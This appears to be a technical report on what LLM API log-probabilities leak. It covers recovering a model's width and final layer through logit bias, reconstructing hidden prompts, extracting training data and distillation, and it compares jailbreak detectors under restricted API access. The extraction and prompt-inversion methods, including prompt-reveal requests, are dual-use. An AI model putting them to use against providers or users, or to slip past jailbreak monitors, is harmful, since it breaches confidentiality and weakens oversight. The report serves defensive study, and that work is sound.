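| no | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| never | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| always | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 15 |

For prompt A, "always" gets 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. An outsider who sees only the last three columns can work out that C equals A plus twice B. Every further prompt will also give a combination of A and B, because two numbers determine all five logits. However many prompts the outsider tries, only two of the lists will be independent, which shows that the model's width is two.

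The outsider can also fill in missing values. If a fourth prompt gives "yes" a logit of 2 and "no" a logit of −1, only A minus B fits, so the other three logits must be 1, 3 and 3. On a real model, someone who has already collected enough full lists can reconstruct each new list from about as many values as the model's width.

APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, but this doesn't prevent the leak. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by every possible token at that position, and subtracting the average log-probability at that position removes the constant. Finlayson and colleagues prove that a model's probabilities, like its logits, span no more dimensions than its hidden state has.

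Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where they drop sharply. They tested this on six open models of known width. The estimated width was within one of the true value for five of them, but for GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768. They traced the difference to the model itself, which effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

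The same lists reveal W, but not uniquely. Multiplying W by any invertible matrix, and every hidden state by that matrix's inverse, leaves the logits unchanged, so outputs alone can't show which version the model contains.

### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini's group tested the method on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. The costs are API fees.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
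|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the group not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The group recovered W only for ada and babbage, with a typical error below 0.001 per weight after allowing for the ambiguity. In the group's tests on open models, the recovered weights of a randomly initialised model were off by about 0.02.

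The attack steals real weights, but only a small share of them. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, W has 32,000 rows of 4,096 entries, or about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one. The width is also a clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret, because larger models tend to be wider.

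Finlayson and colleagues found the same leak independently. They collected nearly 6,000 full distributions from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the estimate. They inferred from this that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, as most known models of that width do.

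The guess is plausible but less certain than the measurement, because widths aren't always powers of two. Carlini's group found a width of 1,536 for babbage-002, and some LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. Estimating the parameter count from the width is even less certain. Finlayson's group notes that the total could be much higher if the model activates only some of its parameters for each token.

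The set of outputs a model can produce also works as a signature. Finlayson's group found that an output from one checkpoint of Pythia 70M, a small open model, matched that checkpoint's signature but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. A customer could use the signature to distinguish kinds of update. If the logits change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A new signature suggests that the provider has retrained the last layer too.

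### Leaks from one log-probability, or none

These attacks used logit bias to reveal many more log-probabilities than the API returned by default. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a much stricter API, which has no logit bias and returns only the log-probability of each token the model picks. The dimension argument still applies because it works with any set of tokens larger than the model's width, and repeated sampling eventually reveals enough log-probabilities.

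Across 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average, but it was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models with at least three billion parameters, the group also estimated the number of layers and parameters from response times, with average errors of about 53%. Hiding log-probabilities would not remove the timing information.

The attack is far more expensive than the earlier ones. For models with billions of parameters, it needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at an illustrative $1 per million. A provider should notice an account that buys that many tokens. A competitor might pay that much for the exact design of a leading model, but probably not for an estimate of its width that could be off by 23%.

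An interface that removes log-probabilities but keeps logit bias can also still leak logits. Carlini's group recovered them from interfaces that returned only text by finding how much bias was needed to change the model's choice of token, which shows how far apart two logits are. The attack was about ten times cheaper when log-probabilities were also available.

*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) describes how a model's chosen tokens can reveal the overall level of its logits. Even a complete list of log-probabilities hides this level, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between storable values grow as the values get larger. In a common 16-bit format, values between 16 and 32 are 1/64 apart and values between 32 and 64 are 1/32 apart. A small lead that decides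 between two tokens at one level can therefore be rounded away at another, so adding well-chosen biases to the logits makes the model's choices reveal the level. As a remedy, the paper analyses subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias.

A provider could also disguise the width of a model's hidden state. Carlini's group padded the hidden state of GPT-2 Small with random noise, which made it appear to have 1,024 entries instead of 768. The noise is too small to materially affect the model's predictions.

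### Reconstructing hidden prompts

Businesses often put confidential instructions before a user's message. The next-token distribution depends on the model's entire input, so it carries information about those instructions.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. When the replaced word was far from the end of the passage, the probabilities of likely tokens hardly changed, but those of unlikely tokens still did. The MULI detector depends on a similar effect, since much of its evidence comes from tokens that the model would almost never pick.

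The group then trained a small language model on about 2.3 million prompts of up to 64 tokens to reconstruct prompts from the probability distributions they produce. It recovered 27% of unseen prompts word for word from Llama 2 7B's probabilities at a single position, and 23% from those of the chat version. A similar model given one sampled answer instead of the probabilities recovered none exactly.

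Many of the failed reconstructions were close to the original prompt. For example, "What are the rules of a sit-and-go poker tournament?" became a question about the rules of a Texas hold'em tournament. Names were harder to recover. A question about John Steinbeck, *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize became one about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. An attacker would therefore often learn what a prompt asks for but get its details wrong.

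Some parts of a prompt affect the model's output only later in the answer. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the probabilities at up to 64 positions. This is practical because, by the dimension argument, each distribution can be compressed without loss to about as many numbers as the model's width. For Llama 2 7B, that means roughly 4,100 numbers per position instead of 32,000.

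The table gives the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The text-only method, output-to-prompt, uses a trained model to recover prompts from the target model's written output.

| Hidden prompts | Probabilities at one position (Morris) | Text only | Probabilities at 64 positions (Nazir) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompts | 23.4% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
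| Programming tasks | 8.2% | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Requests to an assistant, some of them harmful | 6.6% | 1.2% | 13.0% |

Using more positions roughly doubled the recovery rate for the first and third types of prompt and raised it about sevenfold for programming tasks. The text-only method did about as well as the single-position method on the first type and twice as well on programming tasks. Withholding probabilities therefore does not keep a prompt secret.

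The newer method also did worse on a newer model, the chat version of Llama 3. With probabilities from 32 positions, it recovered 33% of the first type of prompt, 22% of the programming tasks and 5% of the assistant requests. Nazir and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's more thorough training in safety and following instructions makes its prompts harder to recover.

Most of these prompts were the kind that users type. System messages, which an attacker is more likely to want, were much harder to recover. For Llama 2's chat version, the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the recovered and true words, was 38% on one collection of system messages and 34% on another. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51% and 44%. An overlap of 51% could reveal the purpose of a chatbot's instructions, but not their exact wording.

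An attacker may be able to recover a prompt simply by asking for it. On the version of Llama 2 without chat training, the best handwritten request to reveal the prompt recovered 61.5% of the programming tasks exactly, more than Nazir's method did on that version. On the chat version, none of these requests recovered any prompt exactly, so training a model not to repeat its instructions blocks the easiest attack.

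Ordinary top-k access provides much less information than either probability-based method needs. When Morris's group removed parts of the distribution, reconstruction was poor unless almost all of it remained. Nazir's method needs thousands of log-probabilities per position. An attacker would have to obtain them through logit bias, and Nazir's group says that removing logit bias blocks the attack. An API that returns 20 log-probabilities without logit bias therefore reveals far less about a hidden prompt than readers might infer from these recovery rates.

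### Training data

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, including emails, code and parts of books. Probabilities are relevant to the risks of membership inference, where someone tries to find out whether a particular text was in the training data, and extraction, where someone tries to make the model write that text out.

Membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data, uses probabilities directly, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. But they also assign high probabilities to clichés and famous quotations, so more careful tests compare the probability the model assigns to a text with the probability assigned by a second model that wasn't trained on it.

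*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) shows that a passage can be easy to extract from a model but hard to identify as training data, or the reverse. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of completing a passage correctly, and a model that never saw the passage has a 55% chance. Extraction is easy, but the small difference is weak evidence that the passage was in the training data. If the chances are instead one in a million and one in a billion, the thousandfold ratio is strong evidence that it was, but extraction would take about a million attempts.

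Differential privacy, a defence that limits how much any one training record can affect the model, restricts membership inference but doesn't guarantee that extraction is hard. When the group trained GPT-2 with differential privacy on emails from the company Enron, fewer passages could be extracted, but tightening the privacy setting made only a limited difference.

The paper measures extraction risk by the number of attempts an attacker would need, which it estimates from the rank of each correct token among the model's candidates. Some APIs let customers restrict sampling to the k most likely tokens and raise the temperature until those tokens are almost equally likely. A token that ranks fourth can then have a probability of up to 1/4, even if the model originally gave it much less. The probability can't go higher because the three tokens ranked above it are always at least as likely.

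For a whole passage, the upper limit is the product of these fractions:

p ≤ Π (1 / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the rank of the correct token at position i

If three tokens rank first, second and fourth, the probability of generating all three is at most 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so an attacker should expect to need at least eight attempts. For a 50-token passage in which forty tokens rank first and ten rank second, the expected number of attempts is at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

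The main version of the estimate assumes an API that shows the 20 most likely tokens, and applies this limit only to tokens ranked in the top 20. For other tokens, it uses the model's actual probability. It also assumes an attacker who already has the whole passage and can choose the best setting for each token. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no real attacker could do this, because choosing the settings requires knowing the passage. The results are therefore worst-case figures, and come from open models, not live APIs.

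On passages from a collection of books, the group estimated what share an attacker could extract from Llama 3.1 8B within 2³² attempts, or about 4.3 billion:

| Version | Share of passages extractable |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20% |
| With training in following instructions and in not repeating its training data | 0.4% |
| The same, with limits on API access | 0.03% |

Training cut the share by a factor of 50, and the API limits then cut it by another factor of about 13. Both help, but training is the better place to start for someone worried about leaked training data. The 20% is also a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could extract, because few could afford four billion attempts at one passage.

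The estimate doesn't show how much of the danger comes from seeing log-probabilities, because it also assumes the attacker controls sampling, which matters a lot. With sampling fixed to the 40 most likely tokens, only about 1.5% of 50-token web passages were extractable by an earlier measure, and more attempts didn't raise the figure. That setting can never produce a passage if one of its tokens ranks below 40th.

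Repetitive text such as form letters, which is predictable throughout, was especially easy to extract from the GPT-2 model trained on the Enron emails. So was very distinctive text, which may have only one likely continuation once the model has read the beginning. The group warns that removing near-duplicates from the training data, a common safeguard, could make the remaining passages more distinctive and so easier to extract. Some passages that were not in the training data were also easy to extract, so a word-for-word match doesn't prove that a model trained on the text.

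### Distillation and the limits of top-k access

A competitor may want a model's abilities more than its weights, and distillation can transfer those abilities from a teacher model to a student. Text gives the student one token at each position, while probabilities also show how likely the teacher was to produce other tokens.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, ask how much of this information top-k access hides. They measure how far apart two full distributions can be when both are consistent with what the API returned. They use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens.

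If the API returns true log-probabilities, the customer can add up the reported probabilities and knows exactly how much is missing. With a large vocabulary, the greatest possible distance is normally just that missing amount:

uncertainty = 1 − Σ pᵢ, where the sum runs over the k reported tokens

In the restaurant example from Google's guide, the probabilities of the three reported tokens add up to about 99.05%, so any two full distributions that match them can differ by at most about 0.95 percentage points.

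The uncertainty is much greater if the API returns raw logits, because the customer then doesn't know the total that turns them into probabilities. Each unreported token could score as high as the lowest reported one. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a lowest reported logit of τ, the greatest possible distance is:

U = (V − k)·exp(τ) / ( Z + (V − k)·exp(τ) )

Z is the sum of exp(logit) over the reported tokens. Suppose an API reports logits of 10 and 5 and the vocabulary has 1,002 tokens. Z is about 22,200, and the 1,000 unreported tokens could add between almost nothing and 148,400, so they could hold between almost 0% and 87% of the probability.

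With a small maths model and k = 20, the average uncertainty was 0.908 for raw logits and 0.176 for log-probabilities. With 100 raw logits, it was still 0.809. Commercial APIs usually return log-probabilities, so a customer with top-20 access would have seen more than 80% of the probability on average with this model. These limits apply to one position at a time, and an attacker who combines many positions, as the attacks on W do, may learn more.

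However, knowing the distribution is different from acquiring the skill. The group made a teacher by training a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on school maths problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. The students started from the same original model and learned from different kinds of output. The last column gives the share of the teacher's improvement that each student acquired.

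| What the student learned from | Accuracy | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| General text, no teacher | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top-k probabilities on maths questions | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full logits on maths questions | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 worked solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| Worked solutions and logits | 45.7% | 102.6% |

The student model gained only about three percentage points more of the improvement from top-k probabilities than from general text with no teacher. Full logits helped far more, but worked solutions, which any text API can provide, transferred nearly the whole skill.

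The comparison favours text in one respect, because the students that learned only from probabilities never saw the teacher's solutions and so had no examples of the reasoning. A real customer gets log-probabilities together with the answer, and the last two rows are closer to that situation. Adding logits in that setting raised the share by 6.5 points, with a variation of about 2.5 points between training runs. The student with logits also trained on extra general text, so the logits may not account for all of the gain.

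How closely a student matched the teacher's distribution was also a poor predictor of how much of the skill it learned. By one measure, the student with full logits closed 99% of the gap between its probabilities and the teacher's on general text, but it learned little more than half of the skill. Nie and colleagues suggest that a student needs to see complete lines of reasoning to learn maths. They cite earlier work in which other models learned to reason from the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, without any logits.

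The result depends on the task. When the group repeated the experiment with short programming problems, top-k probabilities transferred 46% of the teacher's improvement and full logits 44%, so hiding the rest of the distribution gave no protection. Text again transferred all of the improvement.

These models were very small, and each student started from the same base as its teacher, which makes copying easier. With a teacher of 1.7 billion parameters and a student of 0.6 billion, training on top-k data brought the student's probabilities no closer to the teacher's than training without a teacher did. The experiments also don't show whether log-probabilities would let a competitor buy fewer answers, which could matter when the teacher is expensive to use.

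Withholding log-probabilities therefore seems to protect a model only weakly against distillation as long as customers can buy its answers. Hiding a reasoning model's thinking may protect it more, since most of the skill transferred in the maths experiment came from the worked solutions, but Nie's group didn't test that.

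## Which probabilities providers return, and how detectors work with them

A developer who builds on a closed model can run a token-probability detector only if the provider returns the probabilities the detector needs. OpenAI returns none for GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models, but still returns some for cheaper models when the developer turns reasoning off.

### What the APIs return

OpenAI's rule depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have a "none" setting, so they never return log-probabilities. OpenAI had already applied the rule to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to *Using GPT-5.2*, the original GPT-5 models return an error for any request that asks for log-probabilities.

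| Provider and models | Log-probabilities | Alternatives per position | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | None | November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Probably up to 20 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 | December 2025 or later |
| OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | None | None | December 2025 or later |
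| Microsoft Azure: reasoning models such as GPT-5 | None | None | Undated |
| Microsoft Azure: GPT-4o transcription models | Yes | Not specified | December 2025 or later |
| Google: Gemini | Yes | Up to 20 | 2025 |
| Anthropic: Claude | None | None | 2025 |
| Together AI and DeepInfra: open-weight models | Yes | Up to 20 | Undated |

The limit of 20 for GPT-5.2 comes from AI/ML API, a company that resells access to other companies' models. OpenAI announced two newer models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on 17 November 2026, but its GPT-6 guide still did not cover them a week later, so developers have to test those models themselves. The Google and Anthropic entries may also be out of date for those companies' newest models.

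Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, sells access to OpenAI's models under its own rules. It doesn't support log-probabilities or logit bias for reasoning models, and the log-probability field is empty in Microsoft's sample GPT-5 response. Microsoft does offer log-probabilities for speech-to-text models, so that developers can judge how reliable a transcript is.

An API that accepts a request for log-probabilities may still return none. In January 2026, OpenAI announced Open Responses, a specification that lets the same software work with models from several providers. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) includes an optional setting for the number of likely tokens to return at each position. A developer can therefore send the same request to every provider, but has to check what each one returns.

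### From five tokens to twenty, and then to none

OpenAI added log-probabilities to its Chat Completions API on 15 December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). At first, developers could see the five most likely tokens at each position, and OpenAI later raised the limit to 20.

The API also offered logit bias. As Carlini and colleagues describe it, customers could add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. The bias also changed the reported log-probabilities, so a customer could push any token into the top five and then work out its original probability. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.5 and a rare token has a probability of one in a million. Adding 20 to the rare token's logit multiplies its weight by e²⁰, or about 485 million:

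| Token | Original log-probability | Reported with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | −13.8 | −0.002 |
| Common | −0.7 | −6.9 |

The rare token's log-probability is now 6.9 higher than the common token's. Subtracting the bias of 20 gives −13.1, the original gap between them. In an ordinary request, the common token's log-probability is −0.7, so the rare token's must be −13.8. If the customer keeps one of the five places for the common token, each request gives the log-probabilities of four new tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 requests. The attacks on OpenAI's final layers used lists recovered in this way.

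Carlini's group told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. In 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it reports. A customer could still use the bias to make a model write a rare token, but the bias no longer moved that token into the reported list of likely tokens.

That would leave a gap if the API still reported the log-probability of whichever token the model wrote. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user writes that OpenAI masks this number for tokens outside the top 20. If so, the masking closes the gap and would also obstruct the attack by Ellis and colleagues, which collects the log-probabilities of chosen tokens over many samples.

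The next restriction came with reasoning models. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the same forum user reports that no reasoning model had returned log-probabilities since. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did not return them either. GPT-5.1, released that November, let developers turn reasoning off and get log-probabilities again in that mode. OpenAI removed both options with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and listed the lack of log-probabilities among the changes developers should consider before switching.

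Even when OpenAI's documentation allows log-probabilities, requests for them have sometimes failed. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user tested four models. GPT-5.1 worked with up to five alternatives per position. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 worked with one, but gave a server error when the user asked for two or more. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had started to return 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

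The API has separate settings for the number of alternatives and for including log-probabilities in the response. The thread also reports that when the user set only the first, all four models answered normally but returned no log-probabilities. A detector that treats missing values as a low score would then pass every prompt, and its operator might not notice.

### What the companies have explained

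Carlini and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, write that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in 2024 in response to the attack.

OpenAI has not given a comparable explanation for its reasoning models. One of its error messages reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" without giving a reason, and the announcement of GPT-6 Astra doesn't give one either.

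Developers have guessed at the reason. The user who described the masking thinks OpenAI gave up on log-probabilities because it was already running a separate calculation to hide information about special tokens (the markers that structure a conversation), but gives no evidence for this.

OpenAI may also withhold log-probabilities on reasoning models because it restricts every sampling-related setting there. Temperature and top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens from sampling, are unavailable on those models too. This can't be the whole explanation, because in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* a user reports that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted temperature, top-p and logit bias but not log-probabilities, and forum users say that model answers without reasoning.

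Fear of extraction or distillation may well be part of the motive. But if the user's test is right, OpenAI removed log-probabilities from that model and kept logit bias. That would be an odd choice for a company worried mainly about extraction, because Carlini's group had shown that logit bias can reveal logits even when an interface returns only text.

### What SPD loses with five tokens

SPD normally uses the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of an answer. Candogan and colleagues could get only the top five from OpenAI's models, so they built a version that uses five tokens at each of 25 positions. They ran it on their two main open models as well, which gives a comparison with the full version:

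| Model | Attacks flagged, top 50 | Attacks flagged, top 5 | Benign flagged, top 50 | Benign flagged, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.54% |
| Vicuna 13B | 93.7% | 78.9% | 11.8% | 14.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 87.2% | – | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | – | 85.0% | – | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 91.2% | – | 13.3% |

The loss seems too large to call slight, as the group does. The share of attacks that SPD missed on Vicuna rose from about 6% to 21%. On Llama 2, the number of false alarms among 2,400 benign prompts rose from one to about 13. The reduced version must also wait for 25 tokens instead of five, so a service has to hold back more of the answer.

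The results on OpenAI's models don't show how much the five-token limit hurt detection, since nobody outside the company could run the full version for comparison. The amount of training data also differed. The GPT-4 classifier had only nine GCG prompts and six AutoDAN prompts to train on, and it then caught 9 of 15 GCG prompts and all 25 AutoDAN prompts. More examples might have improved GCG detection even without more probabilities.

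On GPT-4o-mini, SPD's detection rate also differed between attacks. It caught 96% of GCG prompts but 71% of the more readable PAIR prompts. The average is closer to the GCG rate because the test had four times as many GCG prompts. With equal numbers of each, it would have been 84%.

Some of the loss may have been avoidable. The group computed its probabilities from the five tokens alone, apparently rescaling them to add up to 1. When an API returns true log-probabilities, they show how much probability lies outside the list. If the top five probabilities add up to 0.7, the remaining 0.3 is a sign of uncertainty, and rescaling removes it.

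A limit of 20 candidates should harm detection much less. In the group's experiments on Vicuna, detection fell markedly with fewer than 20, so the limit that OpenAI, Google and several hosts later adopted is about where the benefit of more candidates starts to level off. GPT-6 Astra returns no candidates, so this doesn't help developers who use it.

### Confidence when part of the distribution is hidden

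Free Jailbreak Detection, by Chen and colleagues, uses the probability of the most likely first token after applying a temperature. At a temperature of 1, a developer can read this number straight from the API. At any other temperature, the calculation involves every token in the vocabulary:

C(T) = p₁^(1/T) / Σ pᵢ^(1/T)

Here p₁ is the probability of the most likely token, and the sum runs over all tokens. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same result as dividing the logits by T.

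Suppose an API returns 20 tokens. The first has a probability of 0.90, and the other nineteen share 0.09 equally, or about 0.0047 each. The remaining 0.01 is spread in some unknown way over another 100,000 tokens.

At a temperature of 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability. The top token contributes 0.95 to the sum and the other nineteen contribute 1.31 in total. If the hidden probability is spread evenly, each hidden token has a probability of one in ten million, whose square root is about 0.0003. The 100,000 hidden tokens together contribute 31.6, far more than the visible tokens. The confidence is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 1.31 + 31.6), or about 0.03.

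At the other extreme, a few tokens hold all the hidden probability. No hidden token can be more likely than the least likely token on the list, so the most concentrated split is two tokens at 0.0047 and one at 0.0005. These add only 0.16 to the denominator, and the confidence is 0.95 / (0.95 + 1.31 + 0.16), or 0.39.

| Temperature | Lowest possible confidence | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
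| 0.5 | 0.9994 | 0.9995 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares the probabilities, which makes the small ones negligible. The confidence is therefore 0.999 no matter how the hidden probability is spread.

Chen's group used temperatures above 1 for most of its models, so the probability of tokens the provider doesn't return would matter for those models. For Vicuna 13B it used a temperature of 0.35, at which a developer could compute the confidence almost exactly from the top 20 tokens.

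A practical workaround is to apply the formula to only the 20 reported tokens. In the example, this gives 0.42 at a temperature of 2. That is slightly too high if a few tokens account for the hidden probability and far too high if it is spread evenly, but the developer can set the threshold using the same calculation. However, two prompts with identical top-20 lists always get the same score, even if their true confidences are 0.03 and 0.39. This harms detection more if attacks and benign prompts differ mainly in the hidden part. A developer can check whether they do by comparing the full and truncated scores on an open model.

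High temperatures are less of a problem for entropy than for confidence. In the same example, entropy must lie between 0.63 and 0.74, because each hidden token contributes only its tiny probability multiplied by a logarithm that grows slowly.

MULI, the detector by Hu and colleagues, loses much more, because much of its evidence comes from very unlikely tokens. In the example, a token with a probability below 0.0047 can't appear in the list, so even a hundredfold rise in the probability of a rare refusal token could go unseen.

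SENTRY uses only the chosen token's log-probability, so it could run on an API that returns one log-probability per position. Several GPT-5 models returned only one when requests for more failed. The text-only version of ProbGuard needs no log-probabilities.

### Repeated sampling

If an API returns only text, a developer can send the same prompt many times and count how often the model refuses. This estimates the probability of refusal, with a typical error of:

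√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the true probability and n is the number of samples. With 100 samples and a true probability of 50%, the typical error is 5 percentage points. That may be good enough for a prompt on which the model is evenly split, but it is useless for the faint traces of refusal that MULI picks up:

| True chance of a refusal | Chance of seeing none in 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing one |
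|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost zero | 5 |
| 3% | 5% | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | About 3 million |

The models that return no log-probabilities are also expensive to sample from, because they think before every answer. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If a prompt has 500 tokens and the model writes 1,000 tokens, mostly thinking, before it is clear whether it will refuse, each sample costs 1.1 cents and 100 samples cost $1.10. A service with a million prompts a day could not pay that for every prompt, but it might for a few that a cheaper check had flagged.

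More samples can't correct for the provider's sampling settings. With top-p set to 0.98, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 98%, and never picks the others. A refusal that starts with one of the excluded tokens will never appear, however many samples are taken. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that earlier GPT-5 models rejected any top-p value except 0.98.

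Reasoning may also make refusal counts less informative. In the open reasoning models that Ri and colleagues tested, repeated answers to a prompt nearly always agreed on whether to refuse once the model had started reasoning. If closed models behave similarly, many prompts will produce either no refusals or only refusals, and the count will give little indication of how close the decision was.

Other text-only methods need fewer calls. SmoothLLM and RA-LLM check whether the model refuses altered copies of the prompt. Self-Defense has the model judge whether its own answer is harmful, which takes one extra call. Candogan and colleagues compared all three with the five-token version of SPD, using the F1 score:

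| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD with the top five tokens | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Self-Defense | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| SmoothLLM, best of three versions | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| RA-LLM | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

SPD has the best F1 score on every model, but F1 depends on the share of attacks among the test prompts, which was far higher than in ordinary traffic. On GPT-4, SPD caught 34 of 40 attacks and flagged 19 of 200 benign prompts, while Self-Defense caught 23 attacks and flagged two benign prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, about 5% of Self-Defense's flags would be correct, compared with 1% of SPD's. The sample is small, so a few more false alarms would change the result a lot.

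The advantage doesn't hold for GPT-4o-mini, where Self-Defense flagged 35% of AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions and 25% of the factual questions. SmoothLLM and RA-LLM also performed far worse on this model, possibly because they look for stock refusal phrases and GPT-4o-mini words its refusals differently. A developer would therefore have to retest a text-only method after each change of model, as with a detector that uses probabilities.

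### A second model that does return probabilities

Getting probabilities from another model is usually cheaper. A developer who uses GPT-6 Astra could have GPT-6 Luna grade each prompt with reasoning off, the way SelfGrader does, and read the probabilities of the grades. The digits from 0 to 9 should normally fit into a list of 20 tokens. At Luna's launch price of $0.10 per million input tokens, grading a million 500-token prompts, each with 1,000 tokens of instructions, would cost about $150. The same hundred-sample check on GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $1.1 million. No published test shows how accurate Luna would be at this, so the developer would need to measure its false positives first.

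A developer can also run an open-weight model such as Llama 2 alongside the closed one and apply MULI or SPD to the open model's probabilities. The developer doesn't need to show anyone the open model's answer. This lets the developer choose the model on which the detector works best. MULI and SPD both did especially well with Llama 2.

However, an attack tuned to the closed model may fail on the open one, which may then refuse with high confidence. Free Jailbreak Detection treats a confident opening as a sign of a benign prompt, so it would tend to let the attack through. SPD might too, because Candogan's group trained it only on attacks that had succeeded against the model it was monitoring. MULI should work better, since it can learn to treat signs of refusal as evidence of a toxic prompt.

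Some evidence suggests that a poorly matched attack can be easier to detect. On Vicuna, Free Jailbreak Detection did better against attacks transferred from other models than against ordinary GCG prompts made for Vicuna. But those were suffix attacks, and a small open model may not understand a request in a cipher or a rare language that a stronger model can read. Its probabilities would then be of little use for detecting the danger.

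Providers also run their own classifiers and share some of the results. Since 4 June 2026, OpenAI has let developers request moderation scores for the prompt and the answer in the same response as the answer. The scores are graded, so developers can set their own thresholds, and they don't depend on whether the model reasons. OpenAI also runs classifiers that developers can't adjust. An October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that checks for cyber and biological misuse may block a GPT-5.6 answer, or pause it for several seconds, while the model is writing it.

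Moderation scores are a poor replacement for a developer's own detector when the forbidden behaviour is specific to one business. A prompt can get a bank's chatbot to reveal its instructions or promise a refund even if neither the prompt nor the answer contains anything that a general moderation tool would flag as harmful.

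## The choices between safety monitoring, secrecy, outside access and privacy

A provider that returns only text can still run all of these detectors on its own models, but developers and outside researchers can't. A developer with stricter rules than the provider's needs another signal, and a researcher sees only which prompts end in a refusal, not how the provider's detector scored them.

Providers have several options between returning everything and returning nothing:

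| Policy | Developers | Outside researchers | Attackers and competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Need a second model or a text-based check | Can test behaviour, but tracking changes to a model costs much more | Lose graded feedback on refusals, but can still learn from the text |
| Up to 20 log-probabilities | Can run detectors based on confidence or entropy | Can track changes very cheaply | Get graded feedback, but little about hidden prompts without logit bias |
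| Rounded or noisy log-probabilities | Get less reliable scores for individual prompts | Can average noise out over repeated requests | Pay more for attacks that need many exact values |
| Full access for vetted people | Gain nothing unless they qualify | Can run the strongest tests, with limits on what they publish | Have to steal or misuse someone's access |
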